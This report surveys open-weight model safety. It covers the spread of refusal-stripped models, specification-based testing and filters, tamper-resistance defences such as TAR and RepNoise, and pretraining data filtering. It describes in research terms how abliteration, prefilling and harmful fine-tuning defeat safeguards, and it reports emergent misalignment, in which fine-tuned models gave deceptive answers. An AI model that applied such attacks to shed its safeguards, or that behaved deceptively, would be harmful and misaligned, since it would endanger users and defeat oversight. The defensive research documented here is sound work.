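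Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even more broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Emergent misalignment matters to both groups of people who alter weights. Someone who fine-tunes a model on harmful answers to remove its refusals may also make it less honest with its own user. A well-meaning deployer with a flawed dataset, such as one full of careless code, might run a similar risk, although ordinary careless data has a weaker influence than examples chosen to be bad. Fafuła describes the optimism shift as a behavioural cousin of emergent misalignment, but the similarity is limited, because the edited models bet on rising share prices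 and showed no malice towards anyone.

None of these experiments scored a stripped model against each clause of a published specification, as researchers have done for hosted models. Until someone does, it is reasonable to assume that a stripped model keeps much of its developer's intended manner and loses some of its caution, though how much it loses varies by model.

### How many stripped models there are

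The published counts differ widely because they measure different things.

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8,608 | Repositories of modified models on Hugging Face, published October 2025 | Sokhansanj |
| 3,471, plus 8,164 repackaged copies | Original stripped models on Hugging Face, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 10a Labs |
| Over 3,500, with 13 million downloads | Models made with one removal tool, by its author's count in May 2026 | The Irish Times |

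*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also reports that, in July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. The article, in the newsletter Transformer, gives no source for this number, but it fits with NPR's count of over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May. A count of tags misses any model with its safeguards removed whose uploader didn't label it, and may include several copies of the same model.

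Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool, gave the Financial Times the figures of 3,500 models and 13 million downloads, which are often cited as the newspaper's own findings. Monthly figures from 10a Labs, a security company, imply that people had made only about 800 original models with the tool by early March. Weidmann's total probably includes repackaged copies, models from a surge in the spring, or both. Download counts don't show how many people use the models.

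The growth in stripped models is more certain than their total number. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before Weidmann's tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The number of people producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI classifier sorted the models and nobody checked its work by hand. But the classifier's errors would have to change sharply in one month to create a jump that large.

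Other people then compress these models to run on ordinary computers. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, 52% of them made by three accounts, so the supply doesn't depend on the original uploader keeping a page online. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suit a laptop, made up 41% of the total. TamperBench tests models in a similar size range, so its results are more relevant to everyday use than they might seem given how much larger the biggest open models are.

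### The case for removing refusals

Many people who remove refusals do not intend harm, and some of their reasons are good. Safety-trained models refuse innocent requests as well as dangerous ones. A security researcher may need a model to write attack code to test a defence, and police may want one to simulate a terrorist plot. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, told NPR that models stripped of refusals have legitimate uses of this kind, although his company has warned about their spread in its own research. Academics who study bias or simulate human behaviour also have reason to want answers that safety training would suppress.

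Weidmann argues more broadly that safety training is censorship, and he objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what everyone else may ask. In his view, a model is a tool for processing information, much like a search engine, and criminals use it as they use other tools. He also worries that existing power structures will become permanent if governments and large companies have unrestricted models and the public doesn't. He told Stokel-Walker that removing the refusals "turns a model into an answering machine", but Fafuła's results suggest this is a little too simple.

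The objection about power has some force against the many developers who publish no specification, since their users have no written rules to dispute. But publishing one doesn't settle who should have the final say, and users who have read the rules may still reject them.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended stripped models. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. The company's classifier labelled 25% of the applications explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, a category that would include a legitimate security tool. Public code is also a poor guide to how researchers or criminals use these models in private.

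The arguments from research and security work support giving professionals access to a model without refusals. They are weaker arguments for publishing thousands of ready-made ones, since a professional could remove a model's refusals privately or ask for access to a modified model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, drew a similar distinction when he told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. Weidmann would reply that a system of approved access returns the decision to the institutions he distrusts. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told the same reporter that he felt "a bit torn".

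## How deployers can use a published specification

A deployer who downloads a model usually has no contact with its developer but can read a published specification. The two best-known specifications are also free to reuse. OpenAI dedicated the February 2025 Model Spec to the public domain under a Creative Commons CC0 licence, and Anthropic did the same with *Claude's Constitution* (2026). A deployer can therefore copy either document, edit it, and apply it to other companies' models, including the many open-weight models whose developers publish no specification.

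Deployers need to adapt both documents first. Anthropic's gives Claude reasons for every value and rule, as *Living constitutions* (2026) points out, so parts of it make little sense as instructions for a Qwen model that answers a bank's customers. OpenAI's consists mostly of defaults that developers and users may override, so a deployer has to decide which of them to fix in place. Neither covers a particular trade in detail. Chan suggests that "downstream specs" written by deployers could be more useful than the developer's, because deployers know their own field better and have more reason to get it right.

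A deployer can put a published specification in the system prompt, turn it into training data, test the model against it, or give it to a separate filter.

### In the system prompt

Putting the specification in the system prompt is the quickest option because it doesn't require changing the weights. *MedConstBench* (2026) compares three texts that a hospital might use this way: the American Medical Association's ethical principles, a World Health Organization framework for AI in health, and a short "first, do no harm" safety prompt.

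The full Model Spec is too long for most products to include in every conversation. The code repository for OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* includes a sample run in which a grading model received the whole specification with each of 587 answers. The grader processed 32.8 million tokens, or about 56,000 per answer, and nearly all of that must be the specification, because the test conversations are short. Deployers would find it more practical to include a page or two of the clauses that matter to their product.

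Models also break system-prompt rules when users push them to. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes results for the ordinary gpt-oss models. In one test, the system message prohibited the model from saying "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and a user message tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The larger model followed the system message 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%. They protected a password much more reliably, 96.5% and 94.7% of the time.

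A system prompt is a poor way to restore refusals that fine-tuning has removed. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that existing models trained to comply with every request respond poorly to a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. A deployer who wants dependable refusals should start with a model that still has them.

### As training data

If fine-tuning has accidentally weakened a model's refusals, a deployer can try to restore them with a method similar to the one Maiya and colleagues used to train personas. The deployer has a strong model answer test prompts with the relevant clauses of the specification in its context, then trains its own model to give similar answers without those clauses.

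The cost is low for a small model. The blog post *Constitutional AI from Base Models* estimates $50 to $60 for 1,000 pairs of answers, which it gives as the minimum worth trying, and $500 to $600 for 10,000. A trial with 42 pairs cost about $24 and was too small to be useful. These estimates come from one person's work on a model with 3 billion parameters, and a larger model would cost more.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model on 756 of the prompts that Ahmed and colleagues had derived from specifications, rewarding it when its account of how it would behave matched what it did. The model's consistency also improved on two categories of request left out of training. But consistency doesn't guarantee compliance with a specification, since a model that says it will refuse every request, and does, is perfectly consistent.

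Neither Maiya and colleagues nor *Self-CTRL* aimed to repair a model that had lost its refusals. The approach is plausible and requires few resources, but deployers who try it have to measure whether it worked.

### As a test suite

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) turned the Model Spec into 596 test prompts covering 225 of its clauses. Each prompt comes with a short note on what counts as compliance. In one, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model passes only if it replies with exactly one haiku.

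GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and the note. Guo and Wolfe take the median of five gradings and count only 6 or 7 as compliant. On this measure, GPT-4o scored 72% and GPT-5 Thinking scored 89%. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations without tricks, so a good score is not evidence that a model resists attack. They cover only text, and there are two or three for each clause.

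The sample run in OpenAI's repository took 40 minutes to test GPT-4o mini, with one answer per prompt and one grading per answer. The published scores used 20 answers per prompt and five gradings of each, or 100 times as much grading. A deployer can save money by testing only some sections or choosing a cheaper grader. Ahmed and colleagues have also published the 2,360 prompts from their study.

A compliance score is hard to interpret by itself. Chan warns that the difference between 95% and 98% may mean little, and that a low score may reflect a behaviour that is hard to instil. Unclear clauses also make scores noisier. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models disagreed sharply, and such disagreement can be a sign that the specification is vague. A deployer can avoid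 much of this difficulty by comparing a model with its earlier version, using the same prompts and grader.

### An invented before-and-after test

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes an open model to answer questions for a pharmacy chain. It draws 500 prompts from a specification and runs them on the model before and after fine-tuning. Violations rise from 10 (2%) to 45 (9%).

The company first checks whether chance could explain the rise of 7 percentage points. Treating the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.09 × 0.91/500), or about 1.4 points. That gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 10 points, which is well above zero, so the fine-tuning almost certainly made the model worse on prompts like these. The prompts aren't a sample of what customers ask, so the share of customers who get a bad answer may differ from 9%.

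Someone then reads all 45 answers, because graders make mistakes, as they did when they marked models down for explaining CPR. Five are grading errors. Another 22 are style problems, such as refusals that lecture the customer, and the company can probably correct those in the system prompt. The remaining 18 give advice that the specification tells the model to withhold, such as how to get around a medicine's sales limit. The original model gave only two answers of that kind, so the company postpones the launch.

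The deployer could go back to the original model and supply the pharmacy's information in the prompt, but it decides to repeat the fine-tuning with examples of good refusals mixed in, because the serious failures fall under a few clauses. It keeps the test prompts out of the new training data, since a model can learn to pass prompts it has seen.

The company then runs both models on 500 fresh prompts and counts 10 violations by the original and 14 by the repaired model. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with an interval of about −1 to 3. The repaired model may be as good as the original, but it could also be almost 3 points worse. The company launches the repaired model with a filter on questions about medicines.

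A broad test like this one also reveals little about any single clause. If the model passes all 20 prompts on a clause, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Passing 200 prompts would lower that upper bound to about 1.5%, so the company should write many more prompts for the few clauses where a failure could hurt someone.

### As the policy for a filter

A conventional filter is a classifier with fixed categories. Its maker labels thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy and trains a model to tell them apart. The classifier learns from the labels rather than the policy itself, so its maker must retrain it when the policy changes. Meta's Llama Guard models are the best-known open filters of this kind.

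With gpt-oss-safeguard, a content filter OpenAI released with open weights in October 2025, the deployer supplies a written policy each time the filter runs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes this policy and the content to check, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, read the reasoning when the model gets a case wrong, and reword the policy the same day.

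A clause from a specification usually needs rewriting before a filter can apply it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a principle, such as not helping to make weapons, from a definition precise enough to settle borderline cases. Its definition of harassment alone runs to more than 300 lines. OpenAI has done some of this rewriting for deployers by releasing ready-made policies on six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and romantic or violent roleplay (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). It calls them a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

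OpenAI reports modest accuracy. In its main test, it gave the filter several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the filter applied every policy correctly. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

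*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the filter on 1,000 conversations, with policies averaging 16 to 33 rules. The table shows how often each model identified all the rules a conversation had broken and no others. This is a much stricter standard than a verdict of safe or unsafe, since a typical conversation broke about six rules.

| Type of policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
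|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| The same, in unfamiliar invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Exceptions and conditions are common in specifications, so the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is a serious weakness. Checking one rule at a time fixes most of it, but someone must first group each rule with its exceptions, and a policy of 29 rules then needs 29 checks.

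A filter may also ignore the policy it receives. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the filters again. DynaGuard-8B, a filter built for custom policies, changed its verdict to safe in only 36% of cases. Its accuracy also fell by 7.4 points when they reordered the rules. They didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, but any deployer can repeat the check by deleting a rule and seeing whether the verdict changes.

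Filters that write out their reasoning are slow. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds per input, while GuardReasoner-8B, which reasons in text, took 792. But GuardReasoner-8B was more accurate on harmful requests, scoring 81.0 against 68.8 on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. OpenAI limits the computing power its internal reasoning filter uses by having small classifiers pick out the content that needs a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches.

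Newer filters are faster. LPG, the filter that Li and colleagues built, accepts custom policies but does most of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text. It averaged 0.75 seconds per input, compared with 8.4 seconds for a general model of the same size that reasoned in text, and its verdicts were more accurate.

Other companies have released filters that accept custom rules. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced Roblox Guard 1.0. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes an Alibaba filter that lets operators extend, narrow or replace its default categories without retraining. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists a small NVIDIA filter of this kind, and *SingGuard* (2026) covers images as well as text.

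A fixed filter remains a sensible choice for familiar harms at high volume. Thinking Machines recommends using one, such as Llama Guard, alongside its open-weight model Inkling, which sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play. A deployer with product-specific rules will get more from a filter that takes a written policy, if the rules are short and the deployer has tested them.

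### Who can switch these measures off

All four uses depend on a deployer who wants the model to behave well. Whoever runs the weights can delete the system prompt, skip the retraining, ignore the test results or remove the filter. The law may require companies that modify models to do some of this work, but a published specification doesn't by itself require anyone to do it.

A deployer's customers don't have the same freedom, unless they find another host or run the model themselves.

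## Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that persist when people alter a model's weights. Their methods protect the model's refusals or restrict what it can say about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. These methods are not meant to protect honesty, tone or the other behaviours a specification describes, so even a complete success would preserve only some of them.

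### What counts as tamper resistance

A model resists tampering if it is useful when released and its harmful performance stays low after any attack within a stated budget. In symbols, let θ be the released weights, B the attacker's budget and a(θ) the model that results from an attack a. The developer wants

ability(θ) ≥ u, and harm(a(θ)) ≤ h for every attack a that costs no more than B,

where u and h are thresholds the developer chooses. The first condition rules out a trivial solution. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a developer could satisfy the second by overwriting the weights with noise, which would leave a useless model. An attack also fails if it ruins the model, so some methods try to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability.

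The budget covers the attacker's training steps, data and computing power, and the kinds of attack allowed. In each training step, the attacker shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Tamirisa and colleagues ran most of their test attacks for 500 steps. They excluded attackers willing to spend a large share of the original training cost, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

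Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the attack budget a safeguard is tested against to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an expert with more time or better tools. Similarly, a model that resists 500 steps of fine-tuning may fail after 1,000, or against someone who edits the weights directly. Testers also can't try every attack within the budget, so a good result means only that the attacks they tried failed.

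### Anchoring and self-destruction

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen methods into two groups. Anchoring methods are meant to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. Self-destruction methods let the model become harmful but are meant to make it lose its general ability at the same time.

The term "self-destructing models" comes from a 2023 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues, who trained an older type of language model against simulated attacks to make it hard to adapt to a harmful task. Zloczower and colleagues class this method as anchoring despite its name. A later method, SEAM, fits the name better because it trains the model so that adjustments improving its harmful answers also worsen its harmless ones. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the altered model to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error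 token. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker who then trains it to give real answers should also damage its ability to follow instructions.

Representation noising (RepNoise) is an anchoring method that trains a model to push its internal numbers for harmful questions and answers towards random noise. In theory, this leaves little harmful information for an attacker's fine-tuning to build on. The method's developers reported that a model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Another anchoring method, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal numbers while training it to refuse, so that the refusals survive small changes.

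### One round of TAR training

The best-known anchoring method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues developed. It attacks the model repeatedly during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks work less well. The quantity it tries to reduce, called the loss, has two parts:

total loss = λ₁ × (average loss after simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

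The weightings λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part matters. Before the first round, the developer adds a conventional safeguard, which for dangerous knowledge works much like RepNoise. Each round then has five steps:

1. The developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points during this attack, the developer tests the copy on text about the dangerous subject. The first part of the loss is low if the copy still can't predict that text.
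3. The developer calculates the gradient, which is the change to the copy's weights that would reduce this loss fastest.
4. The developer discards the copy and tests the original model on ordinary text. The second part of the loss rises if the model predicts this text badly or if its internal numbers have drifted from their starting values.
5. The developer combines the gradients from both parts and uses them to update the original model.

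TAR applies the copy's gradient directly to the original as an approximation, because an exact calculation would trace the effect of each change through every step of the simulated attack and take too much computation.

TAR's results depended on how it measured the attack's success. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction error large, the error jumped in the first few steps and then quickly fell. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its predictions almost evenly over all possible next words. To protect refusals, they instead measured whether the attacked copy was still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

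### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B Instruct and then attacked the resulting model with up to 26 variants of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%.

| Dangerous subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
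|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Attacks on models with other safeguards recovered most of the dangerous knowledge, raising biosecurity scores to at least 61%. But TAR reduced general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Developers can preserve more general knowledge by lowering λ₁, but the model then resists tampering less well. When Tamirisa and colleagues reduced λ₁ from 4 to 1 for biosecurity, the general knowledge score rose to 62.5% and the average biosecurity score after attack rose to 39.9%.

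TAR did much less for refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model scored 6.3 for conversation quality, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. The improvement was small for the loss in quality, even though refusals are the part of a behaviour specification that TAR most directly protects.

The method also takes a lot of computation. A developer runs 750 rounds of 64 steps each, about 48,000 steps of simulated attack, to protect one fairly small model in one subject. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors. They found that longer simulated attacks gave longer-lasting protection, so a developer who wants more resistance has to use more computation.

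### How the early claims failed

TAR's developers originally claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a December 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise using the models their developers had published.

The original RepNoise test presented the attack data in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights), the most harmful run produced a model nearly as harmful as the undefended one. They also ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The most successful run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%.

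An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so averages make a defence look stronger than it is. The original TAR paper averaged results over 28 attacks, of which 20 were variations of one approach. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, a common technique that needs little compute and largely broke the defence.

Qi and colleagues also found that the dangerous knowledge was still in the models. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. A TAR model regained much of its biosecurity knowledge when trained on data that its developers had selected as safe to keep. Without any fine-tuning, the first published TAR model answered more than 45% of the questions correctly when testers put them in the model's usual chat format.

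Tamirisa and colleagues traced this last weakness to dangerous material in the data they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They fixed the problem by cleaning the data and retraining the model, although Qi and colleagues found that the new version overreacted to harmless biology questions. They also found a software fault that had made the test attacks too similar to the training ones. In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps. They report consistent results at 500 steps in nearly all attacks but variable results at 1,000, the length of the attacks that Qi and colleagues had repeated.

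Casper and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result they know of from independent testers is resistance to several hundred steps.

### TamperBench's defended models

Of the hardened Llama models in TamperBench, only the TAR version held up noticeably better than the original. Hossain and colleagues measured its harmfulness at 0.76 under the most damaging attack, compared with 0.88 for the original. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 45% for the original. Eight points of that gap came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

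A version trained with CRL, a method that separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests, kept its general ability but reached 0.87 under attack. After fine-tuning on harmless data, its average score was 0.26, better than the undefended model's 0.35. That could help a deployer who fine-tunes in good faith.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models, using the settings their developers recommended. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine severely damaged the Llama models' general ability, yet average harmfulness reached at least 0.70. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

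Some of these defences target weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, and tuned two defences for it. Harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B with Booster, but only to 0.41 for the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with every setting they tried. Booster can therefore protect a Qwen model from a slightly contaminated dataset but offer almost no protection from someone who sets out to remove its refusals.

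### Why longer attacks wear defences down

Zloczower and colleagues argue that this weakness arises because the developer has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then choose how long to train. Each method protects the model only against a limited kind of change, such as small shifts in the weights or a short simulated attack. Nothing in the released file prevents further fine-tuning from moving the model beyond those limits.

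Researchers tested six defences against tampering on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates, measuring harmfulness and ability along the way. All 72 runs made the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The figure of 72 out of 72 makes the defences look more uniformly weak than they were, because it counts any increase, and the smallest was 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model, but the defended model started with much less general ability than the undefended one, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664. In other runs, the attack also reduced the model's ability. VAA on Qwen3 8B ended with a harmfulness of 0.241, but its ability had fallen from 0.455 to 0.255.

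More often, the defences made little difference. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version. Most defences also did little to delay the attack, since harmfulness usually rose over the same stretch of training as it did without a defence.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, used only one attack dataset, and did not include TAR or RepNoise. But they deliberately used a simple attack and did not tailor it to each defence, so a more skilled attacker would probably do better.

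### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Most of these methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and prefilling, two attacks that involve no training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

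Abliteration was much more effective than prefilling on Llama 3.1 8B. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate from 0% to 96% for the SEAM model and from 4% to 62% for the TAR model. On BeaverTails, another set, the rate rose from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. Prefilling alone added at most 9 percentage points on a model of this size, though it worked better on smaller SEAM models.

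These rates overstate the attack's success, because the researchers tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as a success if any variant worked. With a single variant, chosen in advance on other requests, abliteration still succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests for SEAM but only 30% for TAR. TAR's greater resistance came with a larger loss of general knowledge. It scored 47.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the original model. Abliteration had little further effect on general knowledge, changing these scores by less than 2 points.

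Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which resembles TAR but uses abliteration as the simulated attack. In each round, the developer finds the edit that most improves the model's harmful answers and applies it to a copy. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the same edit would produce worse harmful answers, and trains it to keep refusing. The next table shows success rates on BeaverTails for versions of Llama 3.1 8B from a separate experiment.

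| Defence | Fine-tuning attack | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

ART makes abliteration less successful but does nothing against fine-tuning unless the developer combines it with another method. Even the best combination fails against two-thirds of abliteration attempts. TAR's result was 26% in the paper's first experiment and 83% here, so its resistance to abliteration seems to depend heavily on the training setup. ART alone made a smaller model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

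*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run their own copy of a model can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources. Kuo and colleagues conclude that defences that suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in place will stay vulnerable. Developers can avoid that problem by filtering the knowledge out of the pretraining data.

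### Impossible, or only unsolved?

Enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, but it is still unclear whether a model can resist attacks within a realistic budget. The methods that have failed so far don't work well, but a better one may be possible.

Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, and colleagues studied defences that try to slow down an attacker's training. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), they report fundamental theoretical limits on this approach and suggest that researchers turn to cryptography or changes in model architecture.

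Cryptography may prevent tampering only by making the model less open. Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer releases an encrypted model and users must send their inputs to the developer for encryption. Users couldn't run the model independently, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense. Current tools for the scheme also handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a useful chatbot needs.

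Casper and colleagues also see more conventional options, such as starting tamper-resistance training during pretraining, continuing it for longer, or simulating a wider range of attacks. ART gives some support to the last option, because adding a second kind of simulated attack to TAR improved its resistance to both kinds. But the researchers also suspect that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove deeply enough with any method applied after pretraining.

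### Is a higher cost worth having?

Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually defeat TAR, but defend it as a way to make misuse harder at first, alongside other protections. Qi and colleagues agree that imperfect defences may make misuse harder in some cases, and say that protecting against accidental damage would itself be progress.

Casper and colleagues doubt that the added cost is large. They write that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would be a greater obstacle. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that attackers can increasingly get a capable AI model to do the engineering for them.

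Two features of open weights further weaken the case for making tampering harder. Attackers will choose the easiest method that works, so making fine-tuning harder achieves little while abliteration remains easy. And because anyone can download an altered copy once someone uploads it, the added difficulty has to deter nearly everyone who might publish one, including skilled hobbyists who enjoy the challenge.

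A deployer who weakens a model by mistake isn't trying to get around the defence. The TamperBench results for CRL and Booster suggest that existing methods can already help some of these deployers. A developer who mainly worries about careless fine-tuning therefore has a reason to use these methods, provided the model keeps its general ability.

### The effect on legitimate fine-tuning

People download open weights partly to adapt them, and a defence against fine-tuning could make that harder. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this on a TAR model with restricted biosecurity knowledge. After they fine-tuned it on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

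This shows that a TAR model can still learn an unrelated subject, but economics is an easy case. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that if an innocent user's data includes some of the restricted material, the fine-tuned model may perform poorly at everything. A company that adapts a model for vaccine research or toxicology could easily have such data. Self-destruction methods carry the same risk, because the training data triggers them whatever the user's purpose.

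## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The defences in the previous section are meant to protect knowledge that is still in the weights. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Abliteration then cannot recover the knowledge, and an attacker has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable text as well as computing time.

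A behaviour specification can require a model to refuse help with biological weapons and leave the details to the model's judgement. To filter the training data, the developer must also specify which facts to keep out, because the filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents. Some of those facts are useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

### The "Deep Ignorance" filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on biology. They took their definition of dangerous knowledge from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as bioweapons, dual-use virology and viral vectors. The questions are fairly harmless, but they stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The full filter works in four steps:

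1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects.
2. A program searches every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the data, which was the case for about 92% of the pretraining documents.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
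4. The developer deletes the documents that score above a chosen threshold and keeps the rest.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the term search had flagged. That removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final training phase, which used higher-quality text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

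The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP-Bio questions when they couldn't compare the answer options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

### How hard it is to teach the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the post-training defences. A deployer who adapts a filtered model to an unrelated task is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

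The computing cost of a deliberate attack is still low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable text could reverse the Deep Ignorance safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

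Filtering training data is a much smaller obstacle when the removed material is already public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

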